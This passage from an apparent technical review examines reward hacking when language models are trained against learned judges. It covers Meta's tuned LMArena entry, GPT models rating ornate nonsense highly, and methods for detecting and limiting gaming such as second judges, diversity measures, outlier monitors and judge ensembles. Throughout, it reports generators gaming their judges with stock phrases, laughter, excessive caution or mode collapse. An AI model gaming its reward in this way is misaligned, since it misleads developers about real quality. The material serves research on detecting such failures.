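Public voting can become a target in the same way. On the website LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models with chess-style ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI announced that "an experimental chat version" of the model Maverick had scored 1,417. That score put this version in second place. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement on his blog.

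Meta released a different version for download. Willison (2025) also quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for the public to inspect and changed its rules. It also added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to a social-media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

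Meta had not completely hidden the difference. The heise article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the model's name included the word "Experimental" and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. When questioned, Meta said that it tries out many versions.

#### What style control removes

LMArena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth place, as The Decoder reported. The usual way to make such an adjustment is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

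$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $z$ measures a feature of the answer's style, such as its length or the amount of formatting, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes across all models. With several features, each has its own term. The scores $s$ then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.405. If its longer answers contribute 0.3 to that difference, 0.105 is left, and the model would win only about 53% of votes at equal length.

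Maverick's score with style control was 1,307, 110 points below the figure Meta had announced. The drop in rank is easier to interpret than the drop in score, because a Bradley-Terry model determines only the gaps between scores within a ranking, so the two rankings may have different zero points.

The fall of three places after removing the effect of length and formatting suggests that those features helped the experimental version, but it leaves most of the gap to the downloadable version, in 32nd place, unexplained. The experimental version may have given better answers in conversation. It may also have had advantages that counting words and bullet points doesn't measure, such as warmth or praise. A reader commenting on the newsletter thezvi put praising the user first in a mock recipe for winning on LMArena, but this is only one person's impression.

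The adjustment can also remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes a useful step that the shorter one leaves out. If longer answers are generally more helpful, the model attributes part of that helpfulness to length, and a verbose but useful entry loses points it deserved. Neither ranking therefore measures quality directly.

Reward hacking is only suspected in this case. Meta tuned the entry for conversation, and LMArena described it as optimised for human preference, but neither statement shows whether Meta trained on the site's votes or on a reward model that imitated them. Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, and those answers may have deserved it. Whatever the cause of the high score, Meta's use of it was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that earned it.

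### Incoherent literary prose

A voter on LMArena would probably notice a nonsensical answer. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, has tested whether language models that judge writing notice nonsense as reliably. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes his results, which other researchers had not yet reviewed.

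Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote more and more far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The most extreme versions were close to nonsense, but the models rated one highly that had an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and photons whispering prayers.

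He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Inserting nonsense into an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of it.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the work, agreed that a model's judgement can go wrong in this way but doubted that people are very different. His objection is reasonable, since obscure writing impresses some human readers too. The original sentences were also deliberately flat, so a reader might prefer almost any variation to them. Having people rate the same sentences without knowing their origin would settle the question, but the report mentions no such comparison.

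Other evidence suggests that model judges don't simply reward ornate words. *What is Good?* (2026) damaged literary passages one feature at a time. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered a DeepSeek model's quality scores only slightly, while breaking up the sentence structure lowered them the most. A second model showed the same pattern. According to the study, the models may have recognised some of the passages, which could have kept the scores up when only the vocabulary changed. Removing rare words from good prose is also a different test from adding them to bad prose, so a judge that passes this test could still fail Heilig's.

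#### A controlled test on small models

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran a more controlled experiment on open models. They tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Each family started with a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At every stage, the model wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

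Before relying on a judge's preferences, the researchers tested whether it could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained model failed. Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words in 52 of 60 pairs (87%). Some of the others no longer distinguished the texts and mostly chose by position.

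A developer who used such a model as a judge and asked it about creativity could end up rewarding word salad. Changing one word in the question would remove this weakness, although a judge of fiction needs to do much more than reject scrambled text. (An error in the code made the question ask for the "more better" response.) Heilig's sentences are a harder test than scrambled stories because they keep some grammar and a consistent mood. These models are far smaller than OpenAI's, so the result makes his observation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

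The experiment's main question was whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model favour predictable writing when it judges. The researchers measured predictability by the average of $-\ln p$ over a story's tokens, where $p$ is the probability another language model gave to each token. They then fitted

$$p_x = a + b\,(u_x - u_y) + c\,(\ln \ell_x - \ln \ell_y)$$

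where $p_x$ is the judge's probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $u$ is a story's average surprise in nats and $\ell$ is its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable story. The table gives $b$ for the question about which story is better:

| Model | Surprise of its own stories, relative to base | $b$ as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | – | −0.057 |
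| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2, DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | −0.069 |
| Zephyr, base | – | +0.024 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | +0.023 |
| Zephyr, DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 |

Training clearly changed the models' writing but hardly changed their judging. The two stories in an average pair read by the OLMo-2 judges differed by 0.40 nats, so a $b$ of −0.069 shifts the choice towards the predictable story by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the base model. After DPO, Zephyr leaned towards the less predictable story. The estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that the preference for predictable stories could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

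#### Heilig's conjecture about GPT-5

Heilig found GPT-5's own literary prose incoherent in places. He conjectured, though his tests did not establish it, that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models rate highly, regardless of what human readers would think. If he is right, this is reward hacking of a prompted judge, similar to the way Qwen learned to write absurd jokes from GPT-4.1's ratings.

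His tests show how the GPT models rate text, but no one can confirm that a judge rewarded this kind of prose in GPT-5's training unless OpenAI discloses the rewards it used. A model may instead give high ratings to the kind of prose it writes because it learned both habits from the same texts. In the experiment on small models, training changed the models' writing far more than their preference for predictable stories, but this cannot settle the question because the experiment did not test how they rate ornate nonsense.

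A language model would also be a poor judge of fiction for reasons unrelated to nonsense. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality, value and creativity, while human raters did not. GRPO would have nothing to learn from identical scores, so a developer using that judge would need a finer scale or direct comparisons between stories. Small differences in style could then decide which story wins.

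Heilig also noticed that later GPT models called some of his test phrases a literary experiment. He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and adjusted the model to recognise the phrases, but the later models could equally have had his August 2025 posts in their training data. The evidence that the models rate nonsense highly comes from his unreviewed tests, and reward hacking in GPT-5's training remains a suspicion. OpenAI could test this with the method it used for the goblins, comparing the rewards for incoherent and plain passages written for the same prompt.

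## Telling real gains from gamed ones

Unlike outsiders, a developer can see the rewards and compare the generator's outputs at every stage of training. Some comparisons take few enough resources to run after every few updates. Using a second judge and human raters takes more resources but gives better evidence about quality.

### Signals during a run

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the generator from the fine-tuned baseline. It adds up over the tokens of an output, so the average per token is much smaller than the total. For example, 0.05 nats per token comes to 0.6 nats for a 12-token caption.

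If the divergence is very low, training can't have improved quality much. For normally distributed quality, the $\sqrt{2K}$ bound from Aouad and colleagues' analysis limits the average gain to 0.32 standard deviations at a divergence of $K = 0.05$ nats and 1.1 at $K = 0.6$. A high divergence is harder to interpret, because it could come from better jokes or from a new stock phrase.

Another quick check is to run both models with the same random seed and count how often they write the same caption. In Lange's slow runs, more than 70% of the captions matched the baseline's word for word. If 72% match and each match counts as half a win, the trained generator's win rate can be at most 64%, even if every changed caption is better. A developer can leave matching pairs out of a human test to save money, but should report how many there were.

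Length is easy to track. In Larson's third run, the average reply grew from 112.7 to 121.6 characters, or about 8%. To see whether length explains a higher score, the developer can group old and new outputs by length and compare scores within each group. If the gain disappears, the judge is probably responding to length or to something correlated with it.

#### How to measure diversity

Counting distinct outputs catches the worst failures. The developer generates one caption for each of many cartoons and divides the number of different captions by the total. This measure exposed the collapse in Lange's fast run, which gave 44 cartoons the same caption. A generator can also vary its jokes between cartoons but repeat one joke for each cartoon. To detect this, the developer needs a separate count over many captions for the same cartoon.

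For words, the same calculation gives the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number. The ratio falls as the sample grows because words repeat. A generator that picks at random from 1,000 equally likely words has an expected ratio of 0.95 over 100 picks but only 0.38 over 2,400. Ratios are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size.

Larson monitored trigram diversity, normally the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the total number. The result depends on whether the developer pools the captions or scores each one separately and averages the scores. A ten-word caption with no repeated words has eight distinct trigrams out of eight, so it scores 1. If a generator writes that caption for all 44 cartoons, the average is still 1, but the pooled captions have only eight distinct trigrams out of 352, a score of 0.02. In Larson's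 third run, trigram diversity rose from 0.7727 to 0.7732, a change far smaller than the limit of 0.05 he had set for his first run.

Trigrams don't reveal a generator that tells one joke in twenty different wordings. For that, the developer can convert each output into an embedding $e_i$ and subtract the average similarity of all pairs from 1:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

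The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have little in common. A low $D$ means the outputs are similar in meaning. Random words can raise any of these diversity measures, so a high value doesn't show that the outputs are good. Human outputs for the same prompts are a good reference point, as in the 2024 caption benchmark.

#### Suspect cues

Probes run before training estimate how far a cue moves the score. Counting the cue during training then shows whether the generator has started to use it more. If $f$ is the share of outputs that contain the cue and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean shift from the probe, the cue's contribution to a gain is roughly

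$$(f_{\text{after}} - f_{\text{before}})\,\bar\Delta$$

In Larson's third run, a strict count of laughter rose from 5.39% to 5.99%, and it rose by about half a percentage point in both repeat evaluations. Under the original scorer, adding "Haha!" to a reply raised its humour score by about 0.35 units. At that rate, the extra laughter would account for 0.002 of the 0.0092 gain if all of it was in the generator's replies. The real contribution was probably smaller, because the revised scorer deleted most laughter before scoring.

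This method covers only the cues on the developer's list. A broader version compares how often each word appears before and after training and ranks the words by the increase. It might have flagged "goblin" without anyone noticing the word first.

#### The parts of a combined score

When a reward has several parts, each should be plotted separately. In Larson's first run, the trained model had the higher combined score in 265 of 500 matched conversations and the original in 213, with 22 ties, but the average log-probability of laughter barely rose, from −14.269 to −14.253.

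When a reward combines equally weighted parts, the part that varies more can have more influence on training. If two independent parts have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 within a group, the second supplies 96% of the variance and largely decides which outputs the training reinforces. Lange's results on headlines suggest such an imbalance. The generator trained on a mixture of humour and CoVO chose the same replacement word as the CoVO-only generator in 94% of headlines, but agreed with the humour-only generator in 73%. The mixed run was probably in effect a CoVO run, so it provides little evidence about training on the humour judge.

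#### More than one temperature

A low sampling temperature can hide a drift in the generator. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a strange token that is 50 times less likely than an ordinary one at a temperature of 1 is about 270 times less likely at 0.7. Lange's repeated DPO runs looked normal at the evaluation settings after going wrong at the training settings, so the developer should keep samples from both settings. Lange also scored his main models at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2. Their humour scores stayed within 0.002 of the baseline at both temperatures, which makes it less likely that he overlooked an improvement.

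#### Reading the outputs

Some problems are obvious to a reader but hard to measure. Lange read 1,400 captions for two cartoons and classified each by how it related to the drawing. About 24% ignored the drawing, 52% mentioned something visible in it without using the situation, and 24% made real use of the situation. One cartoon shows a caveman painting a mammoth, and 46 of its 700 captions relied on the phrase "the elephant in the room". Those captions could differ in most of their words and still depend on the same idea.

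Lange labelled the captions alone and pooled those from the baseline and all the trained versions, so his counts show the weaknesses of the whole set but not what training changed. Two readers could measure that change by labelling a shuffled mix of baseline and trained-model captions without knowing which model wrote each one.

### A second judge

A judge that took no part in training can reveal errors that only the training judge makes. Suppose the two judges give an output the scores

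$$s_1 = q + c + e_1, \qquad s_2 = q + c + e_2$$

where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is an error they share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their separate errors. If these are independent and normally distributed with variances $V_q$, $V_c$ and $V_e$, choosing outputs that raise the first score by $G$ gives the following average gains:

$$\text{second judge: } G\,\frac{V_q+V_c}{V_q+V_c+V_e} \qquad\qquad \text{quality: } G\,\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_c+V_e}$$

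If the variance is 1 for quality, 2 for the error the judges share and 1 for each judge's separate error, a one-point gain on the training judge corresponds on average to a gain of 0.75 points on the second judge but only 0.25 in quality. The second judge's score excludes the training judge's separate error but still includes the shared error, which looks like improvement. The formulas apply to selection among existing outputs, and a generator that starts producing unfamiliar text could do worse.

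Judges trained on the same human choices are likely to have a large shared error, because they learn the same quirks of the voters and lack the same examples. Building one judge on a different network does not supply the missing examples, such as broken captions. Shared training data may also explain why generators trained on DiT-Reward and HPSv3 both drifted towards front-facing faces.

A second judge should be trained on different data from the reward model, and ideally be a different kind of model. In the PPO caption run, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings revealed the failure while the reward model's score was still rising. But such a judge may be inaccurate on the task. If its ratings are no better than chance, its score will stay flat whether the generator improves or gets worse, so the developer first needs to test it against human choices between the generator's own outputs.

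The second judge also becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 1.9 standard errors better than it is. The final comparison needs new prompts, and preferably a different judge or human raters.

Disagreement among judges can also be a warning. When judges trained from different random starting points give an output widely different scores, that output is probably unlike their training data. The spread in scores doesn't measure the error they share, $c$, so five judges can agree closely on a joke that all five overrate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that training chat models against the combined scores of several judges reduced gamed responses but did not eliminate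 them.

### Outliers inside the judge

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model whose internal representations can reveal over-optimisation, and Miao and colleagues extended it. Their judge first compresses a response into a list of numbers and then computes the score from that list. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ the compressed version and $Y$ the human preference. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours keeping information that predicts the preference, and the second penalises keeping anything else.

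To use the judge as a monitor, the developer compresses many outputs of the fine-tuned baseline and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A new output with representation $s$ then has the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to directions in which the baseline's outputs hardly vary. Suppose two independent numbers describe each output, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the baseline, and a new output is 0.5 above the mean on both. The first number adds 0.25 to $d^2$ and the second adds 25.

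If the baseline's representations are normally distributed, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can calculate how often the baseline would produce an output with a $d^2$ at least this large. If each representation has two numbers, only 1% of baseline outputs have a $d^2$ above 9.2. Miao and colleagues flag outputs beyond such a threshold and track the share flagged, which should be about 1% at the start of training.

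The experiments used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as gamed if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, missing the point of the request, or repetition. In the plots for each model, these responses lay far from the baseline's responses, while the trained generator's other responses stayed close to them. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. With a standard reward model, GPT-4 also rated the trained generator lower late in the run.

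The results are consistent, but they depend on GPT-4 recognising symptoms that people had already described. The method also needs a compressed judge, since Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to gamed responses. *InfoRM* had reported the same limitation for an earlier measure based on clusters of outputs. A developer can still train against another judge and use the compressed one only as a monitor, but the two may share errors if both learned from the same human choices.

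The experiments covered chat and safety prompts, where excessive caution is a common way to game the score. With humour, however, an unusually good joke may be an outlier because the baseline seldom writes one. A generator that writes the same ordinary caption for every cartoon may produce no outliers. Since about 1% of the baseline's own outputs should be outliers, finding none among several thousand outputs would be a reason to check for collapse.

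*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses the generator's activations, the intermediate values it computes at each token, to detect reward hacking. It records them for a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and for a control model. Sparse autoencoders re-express the activations as a small number of active features, which a classifier uses to estimate whether an output is gamed. This method could flag gaming while the generator is still writing, but it requires examples of gaming in advance. For example, a classifier trained on captions with added laughter might not recognise an appended "bonus joke".

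### Lange's human study

Lange ran a human study to test whether GRPO had made his captions funnier. Participants saw 20 cartoons from the test set, each with three captions in random order, and ranked the captions by how funny they found them. One caption came from the fine-tuned baseline, one from the generator trained with GRPO on humour and CoVO, and one from the top tenth of human entries.

Of 77 people who responded, Lange excluded 31 who did not give consent or did not rank any captions. The remaining 46 had an average age of 26, and most came from Western backgrounds. Together they gave 920 rankings:

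| Caption | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% | 1.46 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 18.9% | 41.9% | 2.23 |
| GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% | 2.31 |

He also compared the captions two at a time, and repeated the comparison for the 13 cartoons on which participants agreed more and the seven on which they agreed less:

| Comparison | All cartoons | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
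|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranked above baseline | 74.9% | 83.1% | 59.6% |
| Human ranked above GRPO | 78.9% | 87.0% | 64.0% |
| Baseline ranked above GRPO | 51.8% | 55.0% | 46.0% |

A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if every choice were a coin toss. For the human captions, the probability was below 0.001 in every comparison. For the comparison between the baseline and GRPO, it was 0.28 over all cartoons, 0.016 for those with higher agreement and 0.16 for the rest. Lange concludes that GRPO did not improve on the baseline.

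The human captions' larger lead on cartoons with high agreement is partly a product of how Lange divided the cartoons. Agreement is high when most people rank the captions in the same order, so win rates on those cartoons will tend to be further from 50%, whatever the reason for the agreement.

The humour judge gave the baseline and every trained version win rates of about 60% over human captions, but participants ranked the GRPO caption above the human one only 21% of the time. Part of this gap, like the baseline's, arises because participants saw only human captions from the top tenth.

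The GRPO version's win rate under the judge was 0.4 percentage points above the baseline's, and participants also showed no clear preference between the two. The study therefore confirms a lack of progress in a slow run, but it does not test how people would have rated a generator that had raised the judge's score substantially.

A ranking also cannot show that any of the captions were funny. When Lange asked participants whether every cartoon had at least one caption they found funny, 26 of the 42 who answered said no, though a single cartoon without a funny caption was enough for a "no". A "none of these is funny" option for each cartoon would have been more informative.

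### How many judgements a test needs

The number of independent judgements needed to distinguish a win rate $p$ from 50% is approximately

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the test needs about 780 judgements. A win rate of 60% needs about 190, and 52% needs about 4,900.

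Repeated judgements by one person are not independent, because someone who likes puns will keep choosing them. If each person gives $m$ judgements and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ judgements are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95. The test for a 55% win rate then takes about 1,530 judgements, or 77 people instead of 39.

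The same problem arises when many people judge the same captions. Lange's 920 rankings would be more than enough to detect a 55% win rate if they were independent, but they cover only 20 pairs of baseline and GRPO captions, each judged by 46 people. If the correlation between judgements of the same pair was 0.1, the rankings give about as much information as 170 independent ones, before allowing for each person's habits. The GRPO captions' 48.2% win rate against the baseline then has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points, so a modest improvement remains possible. The probability of 0.016 for the high-agreement cartoons is also too low, because the sign test treated every judgement as independent. The human captions' lead is large enough to remain after this correction.

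Using more prompts with fewer raters per prompt would answer the question better. The developer should hide which model wrote each output and vary the order. Raters should also see some pages of ten outputs from one generator, so they can notice repeated jokes.

### Gaming human raters

People can reward the wrong thing too. ChatGPT users' ratings probably encouraged flattery, and someone who checks a program only by reading it may approve convincing code that does not work. In both cases the rater has to guess at something beyond their own reaction, such as whether the advice is sound or the code runs correctly. A generator trained on their approval can learn to produce wrong outputs that look right.

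A laugh leaves less room for deception, because if a caption amuses somebody, no later test can show that it did not. But developers need to know more than whether someone laughed. A rater who has never heard an old joke may think the generator invented it, and an insult may get a laugh the developer does not want. Raters can also give a good rating out of politeness, without being amused. If added laughter makes people find a reply funnier, the developer has to decide whether that amusement counts.

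The danger is greater when people's ratings become part of the reward, because the generator can then learn what influences those raters. Lange's generators did not train on his participants' answers, but his judge learned from New Yorker voters, so the generators could have learned from it to exploit a weakness that voters and participants share. Using new raters for the final test reduces the risk of overfitting to particular people, but it does not prevent a generator from exploiting weaknesses that most people share.

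### Reading the results together

The table is meant for cases where the second judge has passed a test on the generator's own outputs and the human comparison with the fine-tuned baseline is large enough to detect a useful gain.

| Training judge's score | Other signals | Human raters | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Most outputs unchanged | No preference | Weak signal or too little training |
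| Rises | Second judge's score flat or falling | No preference, or prefer the baseline | Gaming of the training judge |
| Rises | Second judge's score also rises | No preference | Error shared by both judges |
| Combined score rises, humour part flat | Fewer format errors | No difference in funniness | Improvement in something other than humour |
| Rises | Same joke for many prompts | Prefer single outputs, dislike a full page | Better individual outputs, with mode collapse |
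| Rises | Second judge's score flat, diversity steady | Prefer the trained generator | Real gain that the second judge misses |
| Rises | Second judge's score rises, diversity steady | Prefer the trained generator | Real gain |

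## Limiting the gaming

When human raters have shown that a rising score is not a real improvement, the simplest response is to optimise less. Developers can also combine several judges, change how training uses the score, retrain the judge, or reward qualities the judge does not measure. They have tried few of these remedies on humour, so most of the numbers come from work on chat, mathematics and images.

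### Limits on the generator

A KL penalty, an early stop, a small learning rate and best-of-n with a small n all restrict how hard the generator can exploit the judge, but none of them changes the judge's scores. For the penalty, the consequence follows from the training objective (expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence), which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

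Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the judge's error. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one caption is 0.2 points better than another, training multiplies its relative probability by $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about 7.4. It does the same for a caption that is no better but that the judge overrates by 0.2 points. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 cuts both factors to about 2.7, so a stronger penalty limits real improvement as much as it limits gaming.

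Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues add in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that a developer wants the generator to move away from its starting point wherever the judge is right. The penalty for moving away is most useful when the judge's worst errors are on outputs that the starting model hardly ever produces, although heavy-tailed errors can make it fail even then. In Liu and colleagues' image runs, the penalty preserved quality and variety without lowering the task score.

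Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that the penalty reduced the gains more in chat. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-judge design with open models and reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single judge, PPO stopped over-optimising only at a $\beta$ of 0.2, and a penalty that strong removed a significant part of the improvement.

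Weakening or removing the penalty hardly changed Lange's slow runs on captions. Lange concludes that the small learning rate was restraining them instead. The runs kept producing natural captions only because 1,500 to 3,000 steps were too few to reach the broken ones. Using a small learning rate took no extra work, but the captions didn't get funnier.

Early stopping needs a signal other than the training score. In Zhang and colleagues' PPO run on captions, a second judge's ratings peaked at iteration 10, so stopping there would have avoided the collapse to a 5% win rate. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object that early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the gaming. A developer who resumes training with the same judge will run into the same problem.

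Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged but requires generating n candidates for each final output. In the 2024 caption benchmark, it raised the group win rate without improving the best caption.

### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, an output that exploits one of them should fail with the others. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of $k$ judges:

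$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Suppose five judges all give one caption 0.5, while four of them give a second caption 0.2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 2.2. Averaging chooses the second caption, whose mean is 0.6. That caption scores 0.2 if we take the lowest score, and 0.28 if we subtract the variance penalty from the mean with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first caption scores 0.5 under both of these cautious rules, so both choose it.

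Coste and colleagues trained five judges on the same data, changing only the random seed. When they used the judges to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule for combining the scores led to over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with the average single judge, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to prevent it. A $\beta$ of 0.01 was enough, while a single judge needed one 20 times as large.

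These are the best results for ensembles, but a model supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

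Judges that shared their pretraining shared more errors and overrated one another's top choices. Ensembles of them gave less protection than ensembles of judges with different pretraining, but even the latter did not prevent every kind of gaming. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, and chat answers fell into set formats. In these cases, all the judges in an ensemble made the same error, so combining them could not remove it.

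#### How many judges an ensemble is worth

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes this limit with the same formula that corrects for repeated judgements by one person. If the judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ judges are equivalent to $J/(1 + (J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In the paper's tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Under the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8.

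The true value may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so a variance penalty gives no protection against one.

Averaging the scores of several judges gave a modest benefit in a test on school mathematics. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem from a small language model, and selecting by their mean score found a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. That was 2.8 percentage points above the average for single judges, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other rule for combining the scores, including taking the minimum, was reliably better than the mean, but the test had limited power to distinguish the rules because only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among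 the candidates.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a panel of models to provide the reward during training. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but later in training, accuracy on mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator. Research cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, so using judge models from several companies may help less than it seems.

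#### Costs, and merged judges

Taking the minimum score can fail when the judges are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss depends only on the differences between scores, so each judge can end up with its own offset. If one judge's scores for a cartoon are all three points lower than the others', the minimum will nearly always be that judge's score, and the other judges will rarely affect the result. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty to the training loss to keep the two scores in each pair centred on zero. Subtracting each judge's average score within a group of captions would also work.

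An ensemble multiplies the cost of training and running a judge. Merging avoids the running cost by averaging the judges' weights into one network:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \theta_i$$

*UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which merged judges were more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. But averaging networks generally works only if they started from the same pretrained weights, and a shared start also gave Eisenstein and colleagues' judges similar errors. Developers can also save memory by training several output layers on one network, which would be easy with Lange's caption judge because he trained only the output layer. However, those judges would all miss anything in a drawing that the network fails to detect.

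None of the four humour training experiments combined scores from several humour judges. A reader of the 2025 joke experiment suggested averaging the ratings of three models, but worried that jokes designed by a committee would be bad. That worry applies most to taking the lowest score. If four judges rate a joke highly and a fifth gives it a low score because it misinterprets the joke, the joke gets the low score. The rule therefore favours jokes that every judge rates as acceptable over jokes that most judges rate highly.

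### Changing how training uses the score

*Pref-GRPO* has a judge compare the pictures in each prompt's group two at a time. Each picture's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, replaces its score in GRPO's advantage formula. This limits the reward for an extreme score. If one of eight captions scores far above seven equal ones, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. With win rates and a clear order among the eight, the top caption's advantage is 1.53, however large its lead.

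*Pref-GRPO* claims that win rates are also less sensitive to small errors in the score because they spread the outputs between 0 and 1. This helps only if the judge's direct comparisons are more accurate than the differences between its separate scores. When eight jokes are equally funny, a judge that always names a winner will still rank them, and the top one will receive the same 1.53. Allowing ties would reduce this problem.

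Several studies of creative writing favour comparing outputs over scoring them singly. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used a pairwise judge to train a 32-billion-parameter model without first fine-tuning it on examples, and reports strong resistance to reward hacking. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparisons suit human intuition, reduce the effect of a prompt's difficulty and discourage needless length. The argument about difficulty matters little under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average reward. A judge that gives absurd jokes high scores may well also prefer them in pairwise comparisons.

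Comparing every pair among eight captions takes 28 judgements instead of eight scores, or 56 if the developer swaps the order to cancel a preference for the first option. The average win rate in a group is also always one half, so the developer can't tell from the training curve whether the generator is improving, and has to compare its outputs with a fixed set, such as the baseline's captions. Researchers have used pairwise judges to choose among finished jokes, but none of the four training experiments used group win rates as the reward.

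#### Caps and targets

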